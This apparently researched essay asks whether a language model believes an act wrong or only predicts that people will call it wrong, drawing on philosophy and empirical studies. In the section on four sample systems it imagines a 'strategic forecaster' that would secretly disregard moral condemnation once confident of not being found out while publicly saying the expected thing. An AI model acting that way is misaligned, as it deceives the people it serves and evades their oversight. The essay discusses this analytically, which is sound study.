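# When an AI system believes an act is wrong and when it only predicts that people will say so

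## What separates believing an act wrong from predicting that people will call it wrong?

A moral belief is about whether an act is right or wrong, rather than whether other people judge it so. The distinction rarely matters in daily life, because a person who thinks fare-dodging is wrong usually expects others to think so too, and if her view differs from theirs she can say which she means. It is harder to tell the two apart in language models, the AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing and answer in text. Because they learned about right and wrong from what people wrote, a model's reply "that would be wrong" could reflect a view about the act or a very good guess about what people tend to say. Which it is depends partly on what beliefs are, a question for the philosophy of mind, partly on what moral judgments are, a question for metaethics, and partly on what goes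 on inside the models, which researchers study by experiment.

Suppose a hospital secretly sells its patients' data without their consent and spends the money on a free clinic for people who could not otherwise see a doctor. Someone describes this to an AI system and asks whether the hospital acted wrongly. The system answers with one word, "wrong".

### Three contents behind one word

At least three different states could lead the system to produce the word "wrong". It might represent that the sale is wrong, that people judge the sale wrong, or only that the next word in a text like this one will be "wrong".

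The claim about the sale and the claim about people can be true or false independently of each other. If the clinic becomes famous and the public forgives the hospital, the claim about people becomes false, but the claim about the sale may well still be true, since the patients have not consented. Or the same facts could appear in a short story in which the hospital's finance director defends himself to the board. If the text stops at "What we did was morally", the most likely next word is "justified", even if every reader of the story condemns him.

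A verdict, as used here, is a judgment that a particular act is wrong, permissible or required, and a forecast is a prediction of the verdict that some person or group will give. The worry is that an AI system's forecast can be mistaken for a verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a related worry. It separates moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for moral reasons, and takes from Haas and colleagues the idea of a "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes that problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The two worries overlap but differ, because a system could reason long and well about the hospital and still be reasoning only about what people will say.

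Models give different answers to different questions about the same act. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The prompts asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. The median share of "yes" answers about rightness was above 0.9 for every model. Predictions of what people do were much lower and fell as the relationship grew closer, while the models' own decisions stayed near their answers about rightness. So the models distinguish what is right from what people do, but the experiment did not ask whether people would *call* reporting right. A model that answered "Is it right?" by predicting people's verdicts would have produced much the same pattern.

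### Credence and forecast

The difference is easier to see with numbers. A credence is the numerical counterpart of a belief, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it: how sure someone is that a proposition is true. A forecast, in its numerical form, is the share of people whom someone expects to give a certain verdict. A system can be 95% sure that the sale is wrong and expect 60% of people to say so. There is no inconsistency in this, since the first number is about the sale and the second is about a population. (How sure the system is of its 60% is a third number again.)

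The two quantities can still influence each other. Let *c* be the system's credence that the sale is wrong, *a* the share of people it expects to say "wrong" if the sale is wrong, and *b* the share it expects to say "wrong" if the sale is not. Its forecast is then

*F* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

With *c* = 0.95, *a* = 0.61 and *b* = 0.41, the forecast is 0.5795 + 0.0205, or 60%. A system that is only 20% sure the sale is wrong can make the same forecast. If it expects 80% of people to say "wrong" if the sale is wrong and 55% if it is not, its forecast is 0.16 + 0.44, also 60%. So to work out a system's credence from its forecast, we would also need to know how closely the system thinks popular opinion follows the moral truth.

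Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, measured people's beliefs about questions of fact separately from their predictions of what others would say. They asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, how confident each person was, and how many others would agree. Most people wrongly said yes. Those who said no were about as confident as the majority, yet they expected to be outnumbered. The paper's model of an ideal reasoner shows that this combination is rational. In the model, a "no" voter assigns a 5/6 probability to the answer being no, in which case two-thirds of people say yes, and a 1/6 probability to the answer being yes, in which case 20/21 of people say yes. The expected share of "yes" votes is 5/6 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 20/21, or 5/7. The voter is therefore 83% confident in an answer that they expect only 29% of people to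 give.

The question about the hospital has no equivalent of the atlas that settles the question about Pennsylvania. Still, on moral questions too, what people predict others will judge wrong can differ from what people themselves judge wrong. In Ipsos' *Perceptions are not reality* (2016), a survey across 40 countries, Dutch respondents guessed on average that 34% of their compatriots found sex before marriage morally unacceptable, when the actual figure was 5%. Turkish respondents guessed too low, at 72% against an actual 91%. Americans were close on abortion (48% against 49%). The guesses and the actual figures came from separate surveys, so they show gaps between national averages, not what any one person both believed and predicted.

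Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured both people's own views and their predictions of others' views. In sessions of 30, they anonymously asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% agreed. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, although they had an incentive to guess accurately. The researchers then told half of the men the true number. Of the men who were not told, 23% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. The researchers did not ask for the men's own opinions again, so the information may have changed a few minds. But most of the men already supported women's work, and the more natural reading is that correcting their predictions changed what they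 did without changing their own views. This matters for AI systems because it means that acting in line with a moral view can depend on a prediction of what others think as well as on the view itself.

### Content and attitude

Philosophers usually treat belief as a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the general form as a subject taking some attitude toward a proposition. For example, one person hopes that it will rain, another doubts it, and a third believes it. The proposition is the content of the state, or what it represents, and the attitude is how the subject holds that content. A state is a moral belief only if its content is a moral proposition and the subject's attitude toward it is belief.

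If a system predicts that people will condemn the hospital, it may have a perfectly good belief, but that belief is about people rather than about whether the sale was wrong. Other states have the right content but are not beliefs. The hospital's lawyer, for example, may suppose for the sake of argument that the sale was wrong, to see what would follow in court. If the sale was in fact permissible, a nurse who believes it was wrong is mistaken, but the lawyer is not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses this kind of contrast to distinguish belief from other representational states: truth is the standard of correctness for a belief, so a false belief is defective because it is false. Desire also differs from belief, since someone who wants the public to condemn the hospital has not made an error if the public does not.

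So finding the proposition "the sale is wrong" inside a model would not be enough to show that the model believes it. The model might be supposing it, or attributing it to a character in a story. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that understanding an AI system requires knowing its attitudes as well as the propositions it represents.

What someone says is an unreliable guide both to what they believe is wrong and to what they predict others will call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps quiet. This person probably predicts public verdicts very carefully and repeats them while believing the opposite. An AI system could do the reverse and publicly condemn the hospital without having any view of the sale.

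The line between the first two contents disappears on some subjectivist theories. Some subjectivists hold that for an act to be right is just for some person or group to approve of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by the members of my society", then predicting that society's disapproval would come very close to holding a moral belief. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson objected that on such a theory a popular vote could settle ethical questions. Also, most people who condemn the hospital would not take themselves to be making a claim about public opinion.

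### Why "moral belief" is usable on rival theories

Saying that someone *believes* an act is wrong may seem to take sides between cognitivism and expressivism. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts, and so can be true or false. A cognitivist may still hold that there are no such facts and that every moral judgment is false. Expressivism is the view that moral judgments are attitudes such as disapproval, and that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express. Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* illustrates this with A. J. Ayer's view that "Lying is wrong" amounts to something like "Lying!!" in a disapproving tone, not to the statement that the speaker disapproves of lying.

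Both cognitivists and expressivists can speak of believing an act wrong. Many current expressivists accept that moral judgments are true or false in a thin sense, on which calling a judgment true adds little to making it. Simon Blackburn, in his quasi-realism, also tries to explain why people are entitled to treat moral judgments as ordinary claims that can be true or false. Both camps can also distinguish a moral belief from a forecast. Cognitivists treat the two as beliefs with different content, while expressivists treat them as different kinds of state, since disapproving of an act is different from expecting others to disapprove of it. The two camps may disagree about the amoralist, who appears to make moral judgments but is not moved by them at all, but on neither view is a prediction about other people a moral judgment.

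### Training and probes

Two stages of training shape a modern language model. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. This stage directly rewards the third content, the one about the next word. Representing what the writer thinks, or even what is true, may help the model make that prediction.

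Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an influential method. A model first criticises and revises its own answers, and the developer trains it further on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The only human oversight comes from a written list of principles. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a much longer document, some 20,000 words on the values and character of Anthropic's model Claude, which the company uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. That document, *Claude's Constitution*, states that Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role of human text in its training. This is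 a reason to think the concept of wrongness is available to such a model, but it doesn't show whether the model applies the concept to the hospital or only keeps track of how people apply it.

Researchers often look inside a model with probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from the model's internal activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), for instance, trained probes to tell sentences about care, fairness, loyalty and three other moral themes from matched neutral sentences, with one probe for each theme at each of a model's 16 layers. Researchers tend to keep probes linear, so that each one only takes a weighted sum of the activity. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a more complex probe might learn something new instead of finding what the model already represents explicitly.

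Researchers can misinterpret what even a good probe has found. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models with unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may complete with "justified" or "wrong". The internal features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". The components that affected the answer did more than respond to that word, since they also mattered when the prompt didn't ask for a judgment. Removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39% on a separate set of scenarios, compared with 1 to 3% for components picked at random. But these components worked in much the same way for rudeness, imprudence and bad reasoning as for moral wrongs.

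This is decent evidence that models evaluate conduct with some general machinery rather than just completing a familiar phrase. It cannot show whether that machinery tracks wrongness or human opinion. Liga and colleagues kept a pair of phrases only if at least four of five annotators agreed on which version was better. That rule was sensible for their purposes, but it means that in every pair the better act is also the one people prefer. A test of the difference would need cases where the better act is not the one people prefer, and a way to establish that this is so.

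### Four sample systems and four tests

Four imagined systems give the problem a definite shape. All of them can answer "wrong" about the hospital.

The text predictor has only been pre-trained. It assigns a high probability to "wrong" after the description and the words "The sale was", and to "justified" after the finance director's speech.

The verdict classifier learned from descriptions of acts that people had rated as wrong or acceptable. It takes the facts about the hospital and returns a label. Its training rewarded it for matching the raters, even when they were mistaken.

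The assistant has had both pre-training and post-training. It holds conversations, gives reasons and carries out tasks, so a user could ask it why the sale was wrong, or ask it to arrange such a sale.

The strategic forecaster is the most worrying of the four. It predicts verdicts only to avoid opposition to its plans. If it ran the hospital, it would estimate how many people would condemn the sale and whether they would find out. Once it was confident that the sale would stay secret, it would disregard their condemnation. If asked in public, it would still call the sale wrong because its audience expects that answer, so from the outside it could look exactly like the assistant.

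Philosophers have developed four kinds of test that bear on the difference. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes, its effects and its links to other states, so they look inside the system for a state that functions as a belief that the sale is wrong. Interpretationists hold that a system believes what the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it, so they ask whether that interpretation has to mention the wrongness of the sale or only public opinion about it. Defenders of teleosemantics hold that a state represents what selection or learning gave it the function of representing, so they examine the system's training to see whether the state's function is to track wrongness or to track what people say. The fourth test is whether the system makes an assertion when it calls the sale wrong, where an assertion is a speech act that presents something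 as true and makes the speaker answerable for it.

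## How well do AI systems predict human moral verdicts?

Language models predict the average human verdict well when a scenario is short, clear and uncontroversial. They do worse when people find the scenario confusing or disagree about it, and much worse when predicting one particular person's answer. Researchers usually measure accuracy by having a model and a sample of people rate the same acts, then comparing the ratings. A system could match people's ratings by forecasting them or by judging the acts itself, so it matters how the system produces its ratings and where they differ from people's.

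### From Delphi to general-purpose models

In 2021 researchers released Delphi, a system that judges everyday acts from short descriptions and closely resembles the verdict classifier. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, compiled semi-automatically from five existing sources. Delphi did substantially better than GPT-3, a general language model that was given at most a few examples.

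Delphi's developers called it a descriptive system. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced it, distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad", an empirical claim about existing moral beliefs, from "abandoning babies is bad", a claim about how one should behave. The developers said they built Delphi on claims of the first kind. On that account, its outputs are predictions of what people think, even though they read like verdicts. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the paper, objected that this conflates description with prescription. According to the reply, a model that hands out moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, and the developers' own list of stages for a machine ethics system ended with "Judge".

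The reply is probably right about Delphi's effect on its users. Someone who asks about an act and reads "it's bad" has received a verdict, whatever the developers intended. But that effect doesn't show whether Delphi believes the act is bad or only predicts that people will say so. A pollster who writes "bad" as shorthand for "most people say it's bad" has only made a forecast, even if all her readers take it for her own opinion.

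By 2023 general-purpose models could match average human ratings too. Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. As Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, and the match held across ages and genders.

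A correlation of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds. The coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1. It doesn't measure whether the ratings are equal, so a model whose ratings were all twice as extreme as people's would still score 1. It can also be high just because the acts are easy to sort into good and bad. Schröder and colleagues had people rate 30 of the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and every average fell either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rule that gave one fixed score to all the good acts and another to all the bad ones would correlate with those averages at 0.99. The four models in the experiment scored between 0.97 and 0.99, no better than this rule.

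### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well because the scenarios resembled text from their training. To test this, they changed a few words, or sometimes only one letter, in each of the 30 scenarios, which altered the meaning but little of the text. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They then collected ratings from the four models and from 374 people, each of whom saw either the original or the reworded scenarios. One of the models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

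| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The new wording reversed people's average verdict in only eight of the 30 scenarios. In most of the others, it moved the average towards the middle of the scale. GPT-4o-mini's average didn't change sign in any scenario. It gave a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners 3.86 and a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted ones 3.81, while people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35.

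The models' differences from the human average are hard to explain as moral disagreement, even though the prompt asked how ethical each act was, not what people would say. GPT-4o-mini gave −3.28 to someone who closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, almost the same rating it gave when the sentence was about an elderly neighbor. It more likely responded to a familiar sentence and missed what had changed, in which case its rating was neither a considered judgment of the act nor a good prediction of what people would say.

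The mosquito also points to a weakness in the experiment, since it isn't clear what a person should make of it either. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people how confusing they found the scenarios, and people rated the reworded ones from 2025 far more confusing than the originals (2.70 against 1.45). The models' ratings were also 1.08 points further from people's on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. When the researchers adjusted for confusion and for how widely people's own ratings varied, the difference shrank to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, though, the adjusted estimate is compatible with a difference of anywhere from zero to about one point. The adjustment may also remove too much of the difference, because people's ratings can vary on a clear scenario if they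 disagree about it.

The 72 new rewordings that Dillion and colleagues wrote themselves provide more convincing evidence. These changed how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was or what the agent intended, and they stayed coherent. Predictions from four models, including GPT-5, correlated with the ratings of a representative US sample at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The models are unlikely to have met the new scenarios in training, so this is good evidence that they can adjust their predictions when the moral meaning changes and don't just recall a verdict. Still, GPT-5's root-mean-square error over all 144 scenarios was one point on the nine-point scale, whereas two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points on average.

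### Asking about people instead of the act

An average rating does not show how much people disagree. Researchers have often tried to estimate the spread of human opinion by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating each answer as one person's response, but models tend to repeat themselves, so the spread comes out much too narrow. Dillion and colleagues instead asked models what share of people would choose each rating, or what the mean and standard deviation would be. These estimates were generally closer to the real distributions, although the best form of question differed between models, and Qwen-3-32B did badly when asked for shares.

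Accuracy also depends on whose verdicts the system is predicting. On 36 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries, GPT-4.1's predictions of national averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual averages, and Llama 3.3 70B's had a correlation of 0.50. When Llama predicted individual respondents' answers from their age, sex, religion and other details, the correlation fell to 0.28.

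Psychologists who want to simulate participants can treat "How moral is this act?" and "What share of people would choose each rating?" as two ways to get the same information. The difference matters when we ask whether a model believes an act is wrong, because the first question calls for a verdict and the second for a forecast. Models answer both, which shows that they can produce a forecast on request, but not that their answer to the first question is anything more than the middle of the same forecast.

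The models' reported confidence is ambiguous in a similar way. GPT-5 was less confident in its own moral ratings where people disagreed more (*r* = −0.44). It would show this pattern if it reported how much agreement it expected as its confidence, but also if it treated disagreement among sensible people as a reason for doubt, as a thoughtful judge might.

### The same verdict for different reasons

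A model can also match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two samples of people who had judged a physician's response to fraudulent billing. The physician either kept quiet or reported the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Raters scored the physician's moral character and possible motives on scales from 1 to 6.

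The models' character ratings correlated with those of one human sample at 0.90 to 0.95 and with those of the other at 0.75 to 0.94. Each correlation uses only four averages, one for each action the physician might take, so it is weak evidence on its own. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it gave the physician almost the same rating for staying silent as for going to the newspaper.

People and models differed in how they rated the physician's motives. Both rated a physician who reported the fraud as acting much more from duty than one who kept quiet. But people rated the reporting physician no higher on desire to help, while every model gave a higher rating, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated the reporting physician as somewhat more hostile towards colleagues, by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. When people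 saw hostility, they thought worse of the physician's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

The models may still have had a verdict despite these results. Two nurses can agree that the physician was right to speak up, and both hold a moral belief, even if one of them suspects a grudge. But the study undermines the inference that a model matching people's verdicts reaches them in the same way people do. It can't show how either group reached its verdicts, because each rater judged motives and character together. The models were also answering as invented respondents with assigned ages and genders, so even their character ratings may have been predictions of what such a person would say.

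### Three questions about the same crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the April 2026 study of whistleblowing, comes closer to separating a model's verdicts from its forecasts because it asked both a moral question and a predictive one about the same case. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each prompt described someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity. The frauds ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's budget by $20,000 with fabricated vendor slips. The prompts also varied the relationship between witness and culprit across four degrees of closeness and used three wordings each for the crime and the relationship, for a total of 432 cases. The researchers asked three questions about each case: is it right to report the crime, do people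 report it, and would you report it?

The models predicted that people would report only about half the time, far below their answers to the other two questions. Their stated reasons differed as well. Asked about a burglar who is the witness's best friend, o3-mini called reporting right because property rights and justice matter more than friendship. It then predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty. Across the models, words to do with loyalty were more common in the predictions than in the moral answers. (The researchers counted words from a dictionary, which describes the explanations but can't establish what drove the answers.)

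The size of the gap seems to depend partly on post-training. The researchers also tried four versions of OLMo, an open model, which differed in size and post-training. Two predicted that people would report in only 11% to 13% of cases. Another reversed the pattern, calling it right to report in 58% of cases but predicting that people would report in 75%.

The forecast concerns what people do, and people often fail to do what they call right. A model could therefore produce the gap just by predicting what people approve of for one question and what they do for the other. The study even describes its question about rightness as asking about an "injunctive norm", a social psychology term that it explains in terms of what is socially approved.

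The study also did not compare the forecasts with what people did. Its four human annotators gave verdicts on 80 of the cases, judging whether each *should* be reported.

The missing question is "Do people say that it is right to report?" The model's answer would be informative when it differs from its own moral view. Suppose a model thinks it right to report a sister who padded her expenses by $20 but expects most people to say otherwise. If the two answers regularly differed and the model gave decent reasons for its own, its moral answers could not simply be predictions of what most people would say. They might still be predictions of what another group would say, such as professional ethicists or the people whose ratings shaped its post-training, so an experiment would have to ask about those groups too.

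### Performance and competence

Agreement with human verdicts measures moral performance, but moral competence also requires the right kind of reasons. A 2026 paper in *Nature* set out a roadmap for testing competence. The philosopher Joshua May, who wrote it with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, described the roadmap to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. It calls for unfamiliar questions, because the models' training data already includes the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them. It also calls for tests that change one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, for example, but a competent model should judge the lie less harshly if it protects a surprise party, and no differently if it is told on a Tuesday rather than a Monday. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he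 thinks future ones might be.

These tests would detect a model that only recalls familiar verdicts, but they would be worse at detecting an accurate forecaster. People's verdicts also depend on the surprise party and not on the day of the week, so a system that predicts people well will show the same pattern. Someone can also hold a moral belief without moral competence. A person who condemns a neighbor out of prejudice believes that the neighbor acted wrongly, but the belief doesn't rest on anything morally relevant.

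Most existing evaluations measure only performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, 52 compared these with a reference standard such as the judgments of crowd-workers or experts, and 33 asked for justifications. None investigated whether a model's verdicts were based on the justifications it gave. The researchers also object to treating any group's judgments as the correct answers, since reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. This practice also makes it harder to tell verdicts from forecasts, because a model that perfectly predicts what people said gets full marks.

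Nearly all the evaluations in the survey also point out the morally relevant facts to the model, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this help matters in *Discerning What Matters*. MINT, an Australian National University research group to which several of them belong, summarizes the results in its overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*. The models generally outperformed non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided moral language. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) scores the reasoning itself, using expert-written criteria for 1,000 scenarios. According to MINT's overview, models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning.

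The newest models compared with people date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very subtle changes to a prompt could alter a model's apparent moral preferences, but such weaknesses may also fade. These possible improvements raise the question of what would follow if the forecasts became very good.

### What accuracy is evidence of

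Accurate predictions about new, coherent scenarios show that a system can identify the details that affect people's moral verdicts and weigh them roughly as people do. To predict that people will condemn the hospital for selling its patients' data, for example, it has to take account of the missing consent and the secrecy. If it couldn't do this, there would be little reason to credit it with moral beliefs about the sale, because it would be unclear whether it had understood what happened. Failures like the mosquito case are therefore more informative than successes.

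Whether accuracy favors a verdict over a mere forecast depends on how likely each is to produce it. By Bayes' rule, every time a system agrees with the majority, the odds that it is giving verdicts of its own change as follows:

new odds = old odds × *P*(agreement | verdict) / *P*(agreement | forecast only).

If a system with its own moral verdicts would agree with people as often as a pure forecaster would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and agreement is not evidence either way. That may be close to the truth for models that learned their moral concepts from human writing. But a system with its own verdicts might sometimes disagree with the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that it would agree in 90% of cases and a pure forecaster in 97%. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the system has its own verdicts by 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93. If the cases are independent, 20 agreements in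 a row cut those odds to less than a quarter of what they were. A single disagreement multiplies them by 0.10/0.03, or about 3.3. Near-perfect agreement with people could therefore count slightly against a system's having moral views of its own.

Disagreement with people is evidence of an independent moral outlook only if it isn't a mistake. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about the rightfully convicted prisoners, for example, is no reason to credit it with such an outlook. Better evidence would be a system that correctly predicts that the public will forgive the hospital once the clinic is famous, but still answers that the sale was wrong because the patients never consented. However, the strategic forecaster could give the same answer if it predicted that its listener would admire a principled stand. Whether even perfect accuracy could amount to holding the verdicts is a further question, but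 the accuracy measured so far is compatible with all four sample systems. Telling these systems apart requires examining what the state behind the answer does inside each one.

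## What must an internal state do to count as a belief that an act is wrong?

Functionalists count a state as the belief that the hospital's sale was wrong if it has the causes and effects of such a belief. Facts about the sale should cause the state, so news that the patients never consented should strengthen it. The system should be able to reason from it, for example by combining it with the belief that wrongdoers should compensate their victims to conclude that the hospital should compensate its patients. The state should also affect what the system does when nobody mentions the sale, such as when it drafts a privacy policy for another hospital.

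A forecast that people will condemn the sale has different causes and effects from a belief that the sale is wrong. Polls and headlines should strengthen the forecast, and the system should use it to estimate how many people will sign a petition or whether the director will resign. Both states can lead the system to answer "wrong", so functionalists look at what else each state does.

Philosophers disagree about how closely a state's role must resemble the role that beliefs play in people. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have beliefs under narrow dispositionalism, the view that a belief consists entirely of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. Psychofunctionalists, who define a belief by the role that human psychology assigns to it, may deny this because these systems work so differently from us inside. The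 tests below mostly suit the more permissive view, and a strict psychofunctionalist could accept every result and still deny that the system believes anything.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting an internal state of a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The standards apply to internal states because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs work badly on a model. Economists, for example, pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and change every number in the model's internal activity.

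**Accuracy** requires the state to mostly mark true claims as true, on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. This rules out disputed claims as test questions. Herrmann and Levinstein give "humans have free will" as an example, and "the sale was wrong" also has no agreed answer.

If researchers tested only easy moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, they couldn't tell whether a state tracked wrongness or popular opinion, because the right answer to those questions is also the popular one. The same problem exists for facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a set of well-settled claims can't separate "true" from "true and believed by most Westerners".

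Past moral errors help a little in distinguishing a belief that an act is wrong from a prediction that people will call it wrong. Most white residents of Charleston in 1830 would presumably have called slavery permissible, so a state that marks slavery as wrong isn't tracking their opinion, but it could still be tracking ours. The same problem arises for any moral question we feel confident enough to use as a test, because our own opinion will match the answer we count as correct.

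Something can have moral beliefs even if we can't check whether they are accurate. Some philosophers think that every claim that an act is wrong is false, but they don't deny that people believe such claims. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy in every domain. A researcher could use geography questions to establish that a certain internal state marks claims as true, then see how the same state marks "the sale was wrong". This works only if the model marks truth the same way in both subjects (uniformity).

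We could also check whether the state is reasonable given the facts of the case. Herrmann and Levinstein reject reasonableness as a general standard because it is much harder to test than truth. For moral content, though, it may be the best available substitute for truth, since people who disagree about the sale can still agree that consent and secrecy matter and that the color of the hospital's logo doesn't.

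**Coherence** means that the model's beliefs should fit together and stay the same when a claim is reworded. If the state marks "the sale was wrong" as very likely, it should mark "the sale was permissible" as very unlikely, and it should treat combinations such as "the sale was wrong and the clinic was worth having" consistently. This standard doesn't exclude forecasts either. If everyone in a population has an opinion on every question, and each person's opinions are consistent, the shares of people who accept each claim obey the laws of probability, just as a rational person's credences do.

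A state that tracks majority opinion is easier to distinguish from a belief, because majority opinions can contradict one another. Suppose everyone accepts the rule that the sale was wrong if and only if the hospital needed consent and the clinic doesn't excuse the sale. A third of the public thinks both conditions are met, so the sale was wrong. Another third thinks the hospital needed consent but the clinic excuses the sale. The remaining third thinks the clinic doesn't excuse the sale but the hospital didn't need consent. Two-thirds of the public then think each condition is met, but two-thirds also think the sale wasn't wrong. A system that accepted the rule and adopted the majority view on all three questions would contradict itself, a problem that social choice theorists call the discursive dilemma.

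There is good evidence of coherence on factual questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 responses, including probability estimates, bets and decisions with stated costs. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of these responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and much lower for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

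A moral version of this experiment could mix questions about whether an act is wrong with questions about whether people will say it is. If one number predicted all the answers equally well, there would be little reason to think the model has separate states for judging the act and predicting public opinion. If predicting the answers required two numbers, researchers could then investigate what each one responds to.

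**Uniformity** means that the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects. There is partial evidence of this within morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compared the directions that six probes, one for each moral theme, found in a model's internal activity. Their average similarity was about 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The themes therefore have something in common but are mostly distinct. However, the probes learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, so the shared part may only indicate that a sentence is about morality, which a model could represent without judging anything right or wrong.

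It is less clear whether a model should encode moral and factual beliefs in the same way. Cognitivists would expect it to, since they think both are beliefs in the same sense. Expressivists have less reason to expect this, because they think a moral judgment is an attitude like disapproval. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity, the use of the same encoding across domains, mainly as a practical requirement, since it lets researchers read beliefs in new domains. If a model's moral beliefs failed this requirement, they would therefore be hard to find, but the failure wouldn't show that the model has none.

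**Use** means that the model should rely on the state in a way appropriate to belief. Researchers can test this by changing the state and watching the output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that normally recommends an umbrella in the rain. If someone pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might recommend a newspaper instead. This worse advice would suggest that the model was relying on the belief.

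Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to five moral themes, using breaches of social convention as a comparison. Adding one of these directions to a model's activity shifted its answers to moral questions in predictable ways, so these representations affect what the models say about morality. But a representation of what people condemn would also affect those answers. To distinguish a belief that an act is wrong from a prediction that people will condemn it, an experiment has to test for effects that the two don't share.

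### Changing public opinion and changing the act

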